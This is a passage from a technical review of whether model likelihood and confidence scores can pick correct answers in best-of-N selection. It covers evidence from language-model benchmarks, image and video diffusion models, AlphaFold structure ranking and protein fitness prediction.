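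Within a given dataset, more probable answers were usually right more often. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the binned correlation was very strong on MATH500 and weaker but positive on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU. On IFEval, it was negative for this and the other base models. Zenn and Geiping suggest as an explanation that base models may have seen few examples of following instructions. Post-trained models mostly had positive correlations, and the decoding method made little difference.

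The relationship between probability and correctness was also stronger where the model was more accurate. Across datasets and methods, the strength of this relationship correlated with accuracy at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones.

Differences in difficulty between questions could explain much of this, so probability may be more useful for deciding which questions need checking than for choosing the best of N answers to the same question.

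### Answers to the same question

Best-of-N chooses among answers to the same question, so Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.25 and calculated Spearman's correlation between log-probability and correctness. The correlations were spread symmetrically around zero, and only MATH500 had a clearly positive average. On the other benchmarks, choosing the most probable answer should therefore do little better on average than choosing at random.

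Much of the spread around zero could be noise. With 32 answers per prompt, even an uninformative probability would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.18. A correlation of 0.3 on one prompt therefore means little, and the average over many prompts is much more informative.

The correlation tended to be higher for prompts that the model answered correctly more often, although with a lot of overlap. This fits the earlier argument that likelihood works best on questions where right answers are common. However, a majority vote would already succeed on those questions.

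The test is limited by its low sampling temperature, which makes the answers more alike and leaves fewer differences for probability to distinguish. Zenn and Geiping also capped answers at 3,072 tokens and turned off the models' thinking mode, because the thinking models often reached the cap before giving an answer. Models that reason at greater length might behave differently.

Weighting each vote by its probability mostly did worse than a plain majority vote, possibly because raw probabilities make extreme weights. If one answer's energy is 10 nats lower than another's, its vote counts about 22,000 times as much, so the vote becomes almost the same as best-of-N.

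*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* avoids such extreme weights by passing the average probability per token through a softmax, $e^{c_i/T}/\sum_j e^{c_j/T}$, where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$. The temperature $T$ is tuned on held-out questions, and a high $T$ makes the weights nearly equal, as in a plain vote. Weighting by response probability improved accuracy slightly over plain voting, by 1.1% with five answers and 0.8% with ten.

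In that study, the right answer had the higher probability per token in 59.0% of right-wrong pairs. If half the answers to a question are right, this corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.16, which is smaller than the noise on a single prompt with 32 answers. In addition, two of the study's four datasets were mathematical, and maths is where Zenn and Geiping found a positive average. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

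### Making the text more probable

Choosing decoding settings that produce more probable text does not seem to reliably make the text more accurate. Zenn and Geiping found that changing a method's settings almost always changed the probability in the expected direction, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. They found no setting that helped consistently across models and datasets.

Zenn and Geiping found that many methods beat low-temperature sampling in some cases, but none did so consistently, even when they picked each method's best setting after seeing the results. The methods that sample from a sharpened distribution usually found answers with higher probability under the model, but these answers were more accurate mainly on MATH500.

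The same pattern appeared when base models were trained on their own probable answers. Accuracy often improved on MATH500, but results elsewhere were mixed. Such training can reinforce a model's mistakes on tasks where its more probable answers aren't more likely to be correct.

### Dividing by length

The usual correction for the bias towards short answers is to divide the energy by the number of tokens $n$:

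$$\bar E(x,y)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

Suppose one solution has 300 tokens with an average energy of 0.30 nats per token, and another has 400 tokens with an average of 0.25. The first has the lower total energy (90 nats against 100) but the second has the lower average, and this calculation doesn't show which is more likely to be correct.

Averaging can introduce its own bias, because repeated text is easy to predict and a solution stuck in a loop can therefore have a very low average energy. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found that average log-probability favoured longer responses, as well as responses that never gave a final answer, often because they repeated themselves or stopped early.

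Zenn and Geiping repeated their comparisons using the average instead of the total. The correlations across questions hardly changed, while some comparisons between decoding methods changed direction, with no consistent pattern. They didn't report this check for answers to the same question, where it matters most for best-of-N. Any such test should include length alone as a baseline, since choosing the shortest reasoning worked better than choosing by the generator's likelihood on both GSM8K and Countdown.

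### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Power sampling provides the best evidence that more probable text can be more accurate. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sample whole answers from the distribution proportional to $p(y)^a$, with $a=4$. Lowering the temperature gives a different result because it adjusts each token's probability without accounting for what could follow.

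Suppose an answer can begin with token A, which has probability 0.4 and only one continuation, or token B, which has probability 0.6 and two equally likely continuations. The complete answers then have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Raising the first token's probabilities to the fourth power reduces the chance of choosing A to 16%, while doing the same to the complete answers' probabilities increases it to 61%.

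The sampler repeatedly picks a random position in a draft $y$ and rewrites everything after it to get a new draft $y'$. If $q(y'\mid y)$ is the probability of proposing that rewrite, the sampler accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;e^{-a(E(y')-E(y))}\,\frac{q(y\mid y')}{q(y'\mid y)}\right).$$

The partition function cancels here too. If the model proposes rewrites at its normal temperature, the acceptance probability is $\min(1,e^{-(a-1)(E(y')-E(y))})$. When $a=4$, a rewrite with energy 1 nat higher has a 5% chance of acceptance. Karan and Du instead sampled rewrites at temperature 0.25, which worked best on reasoning tasks.

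They compared power sampling with reinforcement learning on MATH's training problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
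| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling improves greatly on plain sampling, but lowering the temperature gives most of the same gain with no extra compute. Power sampling scores 3 to 8 points higher than low-temperature sampling on MATH500 and 6 to 15 points higher on HumanEval, while generating about nine times as many tokens on MATH500. A majority vote over nine ordinary solutions would use about as many tokens, but the comparison doesn't include one.

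Karan and Du say that directly maximising likelihood is not necessarily best for reasoning. Accuracy on MATH500 peaked at $a=4$ and varied little at other values above 2. This is consistent with the sharpening identity, under which more sharpening helps only while right answers have lower average energy than wrong ones.

A later paper, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), found smaller gains from power sampling. Compared with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, it raised the scores of three base models on MATH500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but gave no consistent gain on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Over eight runs of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling therefore mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

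On AIME, power sampling also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Like the empty translation, a repetitive response can have low energy and still be useless. Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite later work in which best-of-N achieved most of power sampling's gains.

### How sure the model is at each token

Other methods measure how concentrated the model's predictions are, instead of how probable the chosen tokens were. Kang and colleagues define self-certainty over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens as

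$$\text{self-certainty}=-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p(j\mid x,y_{<i})\big).$$

One measure of a model's confidence is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's predictions. It is zero when the model assigns every token the same probability and grows as the predictions become more concentrated. Its negative can serve as an energy.

Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends heavily on how little probability the model assigns to unlikely tokens. With a vocabulary of four, the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.43, while 0.7, 0.298, 0.001 and 0.001 give 2.46, even though the most likely token has the same probability in both cases.

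Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows accuracy on MATH and average accuracy over four mathematics and code-reasoning benchmarks, each for two sample counts.

| Choice | MATH, N = 8 | MATH, N = 64 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 49.1% | 49.1% | 47.9% |
| Highest self-certainty | 54.6% | 56.7% | 52.7% |
| Majority vote | 58.6% | 63.4% | 56.2% |
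| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 58.9% | 64.1% | 56.5% |

Choosing the answer with the highest self-certainty did better than chance, but with 64 samples on MATH it gave only about half the gain of a majority vote. A weighted vote ranks the $N$ answers by self-certainty and gives the answer ranked $r$ a weight of $(N-r+1)^b$, here with $b=1.2$. It beat the plain majority vote by 0.4 points on average, in a comparison that used the best of four exponents.

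Combining the ratings badly can do much more harm. Choosing the final answer with the highest average self-certainty gave 46.9% accuracy with eight samples but only 32.9% with 64. A larger sample contains more final answers that occur just once, and one of them can easily have an unusually high rating.

Self-certainty is more useful where answers rarely match and voting is impossible. On a code-generation benchmark, it beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and its accuracy improved with more samples.

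### Removing doubtful solutions before a vote

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, look for parts of a solution where the model is unsure. They define the confidence at token $i$ from the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C_i=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j).$$

A high value means that the model puts most of its probability on its first choice, leaving little for the others. With $k=3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.1, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.1.

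Averaging confidence over a whole solution can hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong, so Fu and colleagues also tried averaging over the last 2,048 tokens, or over the least confident 10% of overlapping windows. They kept the most confident solutions and took a confidence-weighted vote among them.

The table shows accuracy with 512 solutions per problem, averaged over four mathematics competitions and, for the first two models, GPQA.

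| Model | One solution | Majority vote | Vote weighted by average confidence | Top 10% by confidence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 72.2% | 80.9% | 80.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2% | 78.8% | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.6% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

Weighting votes by average confidence changed the plain vote's accuracy by at most 0.4 points on each benchmark. Keeping only the most confident 10% of solutions helped DeepSeek-8B considerably and the other two models very little. This filtering beat the plain vote in 11 of 14 cases, and raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 97.0% to 99.9%. On another competition, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%, which Fu and colleagues attribute to high confidence in wrong solutions.

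A competition such as AIME has only 30 problems, so each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Fu and colleagues repeated each test 64 times, but always on the same problems.

*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested similar measures with 128 solutions per question. These measures changed the majority vote only marginally, except when filtering left few solutions. Keeping 10% leaves about 51 solutions out of 512, but only about 13 out of 128.

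Fu and colleagues also used confidence to stop doubtful solutions early, which saved 44% to 85% of tokens compared with generating all 512 solutions. Some of this saving came from ending generation once 95% of the weighted vote agreed, and a plain majority vote could use a similar rule.

### Do these results conflict?

The results are mostly consistent once we separate them by baseline. Self-certainty and power sampling give large gains over a single ordinary sample. Self-certainty alone does worse than a majority vote, and combining confidence with voting usually improves on the vote only slightly. Most of the successful tests were also in mathematics, where Zenn and Geiping found a positive correlation within prompts.

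The measures differ too. Zenn and Geiping tested the probability of the whole answer, while Fu and colleagues got their largest gains from confidence in one part of it. A weak correlation between whole-answer probability and correctness doesn't rule out a stronger one for confidence in part of the answer.

A weak signal can also help a vote much more than it helps best-of-N. Suppose 35% of solutions give the right answer, 40% share one wrong answer, and the rest give scattered wrong answers. Suppose also that confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong solutions, and that its AUROC is 0.6. With 512 solutions, a plain vote is right about 10% of the time, and choosing the most confident solution is right about 60% of the time. A vote among the most confident 10% is right about 94% of the time, because about half of those solutions are right and 31% share the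 common mistake.

This example assumes the model is no more confident in the common mistake than in other wrong answers. If it were as confident in the mistake as in the right answer, filtering wouldn't change their order, and the wrong answer would usually still win.

It is less clear what confidence measures. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) chose among ten solutions by log-likelihood, entropy or self-certainty, but disrupted the reasoning before calculating these scores. They hid earlier steps from the model in some tests and shuffled the steps in others. The accuracy of the chosen solutions usually changed little, although it fell noticeably for some models and benchmarks. Kim and Kim conclude that these measures mainly reflect fluent wording and familiar text. The evidence is strongest where the original scores clearly beat random choice, since otherwise there was little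 gain in accuracy to lose.

### Predictors trained on past answers

Training on labelled answers can make confidence estimates much more accurate. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on answers from eight language models, each labelled right or wrong. The trained model estimates the probability that an answer is right, given the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it.

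On MMLU, this gave an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama 3.1 8B's answers, up from 0.81 for asking an untrained model whether the answer was right. For Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 0.71 to 0.87. Calibration error fell from about 0.2 to below 0.03 in both cases. At a risk of 5%, the share of answers a user could accept was 30 percentage points higher with the predictor than with Llama 3 70B's own confidence.

Xiao and colleagues found no advantage in having a model judge its own answers. Qwen2.5 72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct, probably because Qwen answers more questions correctly. This weakens the case that a model's own probability carries special information about its mistakes.

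These results compare answers to different questions, so they are better evidence for deciding whether to accept an answer than for choosing among several answers to the same question. Xiao and colleagues trained some predictors without showing them the answer, so those predictors couldn't help with best-of-N selection.

Performance can also depend heavily on the questions. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a trained predictor had an AUROC of 0.88 on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, but 0.6 (interval 0.5 to 0.7) on 164 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Neither the predictor nor token log-probability could be distinguished from chance on the TruthfulQA questions.

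*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tests best-of-N selection using a probe, a small predictor that reads a language model's internal activations, to choose among 32 answers to each factual question. With Qwen3-14B on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the probe's choice was correct 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for majority vote and 87.9% for oracle selection, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one among the 32. Across two models and four datasets, the probe beat majority vote in only three of eight cases.

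## What do images and protein structures show?

Most of the tasks so far had answers that were either right or wrong. Images and protein structures vary in quality by degrees, so a verifier can help by finding a somewhat better candidate even when none is perfect. The ground truth also differs from that of the earlier tasks, since it comes from people or automatic detectors for images and from laboratory experiments for protein structures.

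### The most probable images

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images with the lowest energy under several diffusion models. Many diffusion samplers add fresh noise at each denoising step. Their sampler stops adding it below a chosen noise level. For Gaussian data, this would produce the most probable clean image given the noisy image at that level. Photographs aren't Gaussian, but the method still found images with very low energy. With a model of CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary samples had lower energy than the images it found, whichever noise level they chose.

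These images were of poor quality. When the sampler stopped adding noise while the image was still very noisy, the result was blank. Stopping later gave cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons, and stopping later still gave blurry photographs. The blank images are consistent with the finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that single-colour images had the highest likelihood.

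Karczewski and colleagues also blurred each of 192 face photographs by six different amounts. Blurring always lowered the energy, and stronger blurring lowered it more. A user who chose between a sharp photograph and its blurred copy by taking the one with lower energy would have picked the blurred copy every time.

Across all 1,344 images, the model's log-density was higher for images that contained less information, as measured by compressed file size, with a correlation of 97%. But six-sevenths of these images were blurred copies, which gave the collection an unusually wide range of detail. The correlation could be much weaker among the ordinary generated samples that a verifier has to rank.

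The paper has no human ratings of quality and doesn't test best-of-N. Ordinary sampling practically never produces the cartoons, so choosing the lowest-energy image from a few dozen samples wouldn't return one. It would probably favour pictures with plain backgrounds and little detail, whether or not the user asked for them.

### Likelihood against seven other verifiers

Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*, tested likelihood on GenEval, a task with a clearer measure of success. Its 553 prompts ask for particular objects, numbers, colours and positions, such as a blue cup to the left of a pink table. Object detectors and an image-text model check whether each picture matches its prompt. This automatic check is the ground truth, and the statistic is the percentage of pictures that pass, averaged over six categories.

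The generator produces an image as a sequence of 256 tokens. The first tokens describe the whole picture roughly, and later ones add detail, so a verifier can rate an unfinished picture. The search keeps five partial sequences. At nine points, it extends each in ten ways and keeps the five highest-rated results. The likelihood verifier adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens so far. All the candidates at each point have the same number of tokens, so the bias towards short outputs doesn't arise.

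| Verifier | What it rates | GenEval | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 57 | 0% |
| Aesthetic predictor | Visual appeal | 59 | 11% |
| Likelihood | Probability of the tokens | 60 | 16% |
| Grounded SAM | Objects, colours and positions | 60 | 16% |
| PickScore | Human preference | 61 | 21% |
| CycleReward | Match between text and image | 62 | 26% |
| CLIPScore | Match between text and image | 63 | 32% |
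| HPSv2 | Human preference | 66 | 47% |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 67 | 53% |
| GenEval's own measure | The ground truth | 76 | 100% |

Likelihood tied for sixth place among the eight verifiers. It was better than no search but gained only 3 points, while ImageReward, a network trained on people's choices between images, gained 10. (The shares are approximate because the results are rounded and each verifier steers the search towards different pictures.)

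Some of the small gain from using likelihood may have little to do with the prompt. The aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, yet it raised the score by 2 points, perhaps because detectors recognise objects more easily in clear pictures. Likelihood raised success on prompts with two objects from 56% to 66%, but success on prompts about position fell from 16% to 14%. Using the benchmark's own measure as the verifier raised success on position prompts to 41%, so the generator could produce many more correct arrangements than were found using likelihood.

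Grounded SAM did no better overall, although Gao and colleagues modelled its rules on GenEval's. It uses a different detector from GenEval and gives partial credit for positions. It did well on position (31%) but lowered success with two objects to 51%. A verifier with explicit rules can therefore still be poor if the network that checks them makes mistakes.

Reading off the likelihood took 0.06 milliseconds per image, compared with 59 for ImageReward, and doesn't require turning the tokens into a picture. But rating was a negligible part of the total computing time. The ranking also holds only for this amount of search, because heavier search can find images that a verifier wrongly rates highly.

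### Possible and impossible videos

A video can look convincing and still break the laws of physics. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) tested in *LikePhys* whether video diffusion models give possible events higher likelihood than impossible ones. They used a simulator to render twelve kinds of scene, including colliding balls, waving cloth, running water and moving shadows. They made ten variations of each, with some valid videos and some that broke one physical law, such as a ball bouncing back with more energy than it had. The lighting, camera and objects stayed the same within a variation, so the videos differed only in their physics.

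To compare two videos, Yuan and colleagues added the same noise to both at ten noise levels and used the model's average squared error in predicting that noise as the energy. A suitably weighted version of this error is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, up to a constant. Yuan and colleagues treat the video with the lower error as the more likely one, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

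Their statistic is the share of valid-invalid pairs in which the valid video's error is at least as high as the invalid video's. Without ties, this equals one minus the AUROC within each variation, and chance is 50%. The simulator provides the ground truth.

The best of twelve models, Hunyuan T2V, ranked 43.6% of the pairs wrongly, an AUROC of only 0.56. Five models did worse than chance, with errors of up to 60.8%. Error rates varied greatly by scene. One version of Wan2.1 was wrong on only 13.3% of pendulum pairs, but eight of the twelve models ranked the impossible video higher in more than three-quarters of the pairs with waving cloth. A model that had merely failed to learn physics would score near chance, so that failure alone can't explain errors so far above 50%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible motion may sometimes be visually simpler, and so easier for the network to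 predict. That would be the same kind of bias that gives blurry photographs low energy.

Larger models and models that handle more frames tended to do better. But the test is in one respect easier than real use, because a generator's candidates also differ in lighting, texture and background, which would change the likelihood for reasons unrelated to physics.

The paper also compares its ranking of the models with human opinion. People rated 120 generated videos per model for physical consistency on a five-point scale, and the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.44. For three vision-language judges, tau was between −0.09 and 0.39. With at most twelve models to rank, tau would vary by about 0.2 from chance alone, so the lead over the best judge is not convincing. This comparison is also about which model understands physics best. Only the error on pairs bears on whether a model can choose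 among videos, and the results on that measure are poor.

### Ranking other programs' protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence and estimates how accurate its prediction is. Its developers trained these estimates on known structures, so the estimates belong with the energies trained on correctness.

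Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, used the second version of AlphaFold to rank decoys, which are candidate structures of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold a sequence with one decoy as a template, and withheld the related sequences from other species on which it normally relies. AlphaFold then produced its own structure together with two estimates of accuracy, the pLDDT for local detail and the pTM for overall shape. The rating of the decoy was

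$$\text{pLDDT}\times\text{pTM}\times\text{TM}(\text{decoy},\text{output}).$$

The last factor is the TM-score, which measures the similarity between two structures and equals 1 when they are identical. It is needed because AlphaFold's confidence applies to its own output, which may differ from the decoy. If both confidence estimates are 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 but the TM-score between the output and the decoy is only 0.5, the rating is about 0.41.

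The main test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. Agreement was measured by the Spearman correlation, within each protein, between a method's scores and the decoys' TM-scores against the experimental structure. The average correlation was 0.925 for AlphaFold, 0.831 for DeepAccNet (a network built to judge structures), and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function of the program Rosetta. AlphaFold also chose better decoys, but by less than the correlations might suggest. Its chosen decoys had an average TM-score of 0.933, compared with 0.917 for DeepAccNet and 0.901 for Rosetta.

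AlphaFold could judge these structures much better than it could find them. Without templates or related sequences, its own predictions had an average TM-score of only 0.408. Roney and Ovchinnikov conclude that it has learned an energy function for protein structures and needs the related sequences mainly to search for the minimum. They use "energy" loosely, as this report does, and don't mean the molecule's physical energy. On new proteins from CASP14, a round of the field's regular blind prediction contest, AlphaFold's choice among 150 submitted structures was closer to the best one than the choice of any method entered to do this task.

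The conditions were favourable because the Rosetta decoys came from a different program, which made them less likely to share AlphaFold's mistakes, and because there were thousands of them per protein. Later results for complexes of several proteins are less encouraging. Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin (2024), in *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality*, note that in CASP15, AlphaFold 2's estimates differed between complexes of very similar real quality. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* tested AlphaFold 2 and 3 on 100 proteins and complexes and found that neither could reliably identify the most accurate of its own predictions.

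### Choosing among AlphaFold 3's own predictions

AlphaFold 3 generates structures with a diffusion model and ranks them by estimated accuracy, not by that model's energy. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) explains that the diffusion model draws five structures for each random seed, and a separate part of the network, the confidence head, estimates their accuracy. The main output is the highest-rated structure across all seeds, so running AlphaFold 3 with many seeds is a form of best-of-N.

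Fromm, Ludaic and Elofsson (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes*, tested selection by confidence on 110 complexes of antibodies bound to their targets, all with structures that became known after AlphaFold 3's training cut-off. They drew 200 predictions for each complex (40 seeds, five structures per seed) and compared them with the experimental structure using DockQ, which rates from 0 to 1 how well a prediction places the two partners against each other. The average DockQ was 0.29 for one prediction, 0.37 for the most confident of the 200 and 0.52 for the one with the highest DockQ (oracle selection).

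Results are similar for a model that generates protein structures as sequences of tokens. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) selects among the model's samples using the model's confidence in its own tokens, much as Fu and colleagues did for written reasoning. It evaluates the structures by their TM-score against the experimental structure. The paper tunes the selection method on the CASP proteins, then applies it unchanged to proteins from CAMEO, another source of newly solved structures.

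| Test | Candidates | One sample | Most confident | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody complexes, AlphaFold 3 | 200 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 35% |
| CASP14 to CASP16, token model | 64 | 0.564 | 0.589 | 0.667 | 24% |
| CAMEO, token model | 256 | 0.725 | 0.754 | 0.825 | 29% |

In all three tests, confidence closed between a quarter and a third of the gap. In the test by Fromm and colleagues, Boltz-1 and Chai-1, two open systems similar to AlphaFold 3, rose only from about 0.12 to 0.14 with 200 predictions.

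AlphaFold 3's confidence had a correlation of 0.80 with DockQ over all predictions, but the correlation within a complex averaged only 0.28. The confidence can identify which complexes AlphaFold 3 predicts well, but is poor at picking out the best prediction for a given complex. Zenn and Geiping found the same pattern with language models, and this example shows that it also occurs in an energy trained to predict accuracy.

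Fromm and colleagues traced the problem to inaccurate error predictions. AlphaFold predicts the error in the position of each amino acid relative to each of the others, and a formula turns these predictions into the confidence. When the researchers put the true errors into the formula instead, the selected structures had an average DockQ of 0.51, close to the 0.54 of the best structures in the full pool, so the formula itself is sound. For one complex, AlphaFold predicted almost identical errors for a nearly correct structure with a DockQ of 0.69 and a bad one with a DockQ of 0.04.

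They also tried choosing the structure most similar to the others, which is the idea behind minimum Bayes risk decoding. It was no better at ranking the predictions for a given complex. On hard complexes the predictions put the antibody in many different places, so there is no majority position to choose.

Even an experimental ground truth can be wrong. For one complex, the predictions agreed with each other and AlphaFold 3's confidence scores were high, but DockQ was low. Fromm and colleagues think the reference structure in the database is probably wrong.

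Yin, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches*, found a larger benefit from many seeds. Across 80 antibody–protein complexes, the share for which AlphaFold 3's most confident structure was close to the experimental one rose from about 38% with the default five structures to 60% with 1,000. For antibodies bound to peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, the share of most confident structures with high accuracy rose only from about 12% to 20%. They still found a gap between the most confident structures and the best ones in the pool.

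Yin and colleagues report an AUROC of at least 0.94 for recognising highly accurate structures of antibody–protein complexes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the weak ranking that Fromm and colleagues report, because Yin and colleagues pooled the structures of all the complexes, and a pooled AUROC can be high even if the ranking within each complex is poor.

### When choosing makes no difference

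For small molecules bound to proteins, *Pearl* (2025), which introduces a new prediction model, found no statistically significant benefit from choosing the most confident of 20 predicted positions over a random one. This held for every model tested, with accuracy measured as the distance between the molecule's predicted and experimental positions.

*PRETZEL* (2026) found the same for cyclic peptides, which are short chains closed into a ring. Choosing the most confident of five structures was indistinguishable from choosing at random. Even oracle selection would have gained fewer than three percentage points, because the five structures were usually much alike. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well confidence would work with more varied candidates. Fromm and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 produced more varied structures from new seeds than from extra samples of the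 same seed, so five samples from one seed may be too similar for a verifier to help much.

Some groups now train separate models to score predicted structures. *ABAG-Rank* proposes one for antibody complexes, on the grounds that AlphaFold's confidence often can't separate good predictions from bad ones. *ORIGAMI* tested another on AlphaFold 2 and 3 structures from CASP16. The structures this model selected had DockQ scores that averaged 0.024 to 0.025 below the best available, the smallest loss of the methods compared. But this selection loss could be small because the candidates were similar.

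Isomorphic Labs announced a stronger successor to AlphaFold 3 in February 2026, but according to Scientific American it is keeping the system proprietary, so the published comparisons mostly cover AlphaFold 3 and related open models.

A user with a single predicted complex needs a threshold instead of a ranking. People often treat ipTM, AlphaFold's estimate of how accurately it has placed the parts of a complex, as a probability of success. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (2026) shows that this overestimates how many structures will pass a given DockQ threshold, especially a strict one. The same ipTM can't be the right probability for every DockQ threshold, because if 80 of 100 structures with an ipTM of 0.8 pass a lenient threshold, fewer will pass a strict one. Fitting a separate curve from ipTM to success for each threshold largely removed the error.

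### Likelihood and the fitness of mutants

Protein language models learn from large collections of natural amino-acid sequences, much as ordinary language models learn from text. Biologists use the likelihoods these models assign to sequences to predict which mutations will damage a protein. The ProteinGym benchmark collects experiments in which laboratories made many mutants of a protein and measured how well each one worked, for example how strongly it bound to its target. These measurements, known as fitness, are the ground truth. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation between likelihood and fitness within each experiment, averaged over experiments.

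*ProtLingo* (2026) describes a common way to get the rating. It hides the mutated position and compares the probabilities of the new and the original amino acid there:

$$\log p(\text{new}\mid\text{rest of the sequence})-\log p(\text{original}\mid\text{rest of the sequence}).$$

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.4 and the new one 0.02, the rating is $\log 0.05\approx-3.0$. A mutation to an amino acid with a probability of 0.2 gets −0.7, so the model predicts that it does less harm. This method requires no labeled mutants, but it assumes that evolution has removed sequences that don't work, so common sequences are usually good ones.

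A model that fits natural protein sequences better doesn't always predict fitness better. *ProGen2* (2022) tested models of different sizes on mutants close to a natural protein and found that the average correlation between predicted and measured fitness peaked at 764 million parameters. Larger models fitted the natural sequences better but ranked these mutants worse. There was some evidence that larger models did better on sequences further from natural proteins.

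*RITA* (2022) found instead that the correlation rose with model size on 87 ProteinGym experiments. Larger models also generally did best in *ProtLingo*'s comparison. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies used different models and *ProGen2* also used different experiments. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) says that no comprehensive study has yet settled how fitness prediction depends on the amount of training data. It also cites an analysis of 46 language-model tasks, in which performance improved predictably with scale on only 39%.

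A closer fit could plausibly hurt because likelihood measures how common a sequence is in the database, which depends on ancestry and on what people chose to sequence as well as on fitness. Suppose two variants of a protein work equally well, but one occurs in a group of species that biologists have sequenced nine times as often. A model that fit the data perfectly would give that variant an energy 2.2 nats lower. A smaller model that had not picked up this difference would score the two more equally, as it should.

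Spearman's correlation also depends on the order of the harmful mutants, which matters little to an engineer who can test only the ten most promising variants.

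## Does agreement survive heavier search?

Most tests so far drew no more than a few hundred candidates per problem. A user with more computing power could draw thousands, or run a search that moves step by step towards low energy. Both methods return answers with extremely low energy. The verifier's worst errors are concentrated among these answers, because a wrong answer with a falsely low energy is selected over every correctly rated one.

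Suppose 10% of candidates are right, and the energy ranks every right candidate ahead of every wrong one, except that one candidate in 1,000 is wrong but has the lowest energy of all. The AUROC is 0.999. Best-of-N succeeds if the pool contains a right candidate and none of these exceptions, which has probability $0.999^N-0.899^N$. The success rate is 65% with 10 candidates, 95% with 50, 37% with 1,000 and nearly zero with 10,000. A test with ten candidates per problem would include an exception on only 1% of problems. If the generator is prone to the same errors that the verifier misses, exceptions are more common and the decline starts at a smaller N.

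### A ceiling for yes/no verifiers

A verifier that only accepts or rejects has a different problem. Suppose 5% of candidates are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 45 of the 50 right ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted answers are right. With 10,000 candidates the numbers are 450 and 950, and the share is still 32%. In general, if $q$ is the share of right candidates and the verifier accepts a share $t$ of right answers and $f$ of wrong ones,

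$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{qt}{qt+(1-q)f}.$$

The share of accepted answers that are right doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so drawing more helps only until the verifier accepts one. For 90% of accepted answers to be right in this example, the verifier would have to accept about 0.5% of wrong answers instead of 10%.

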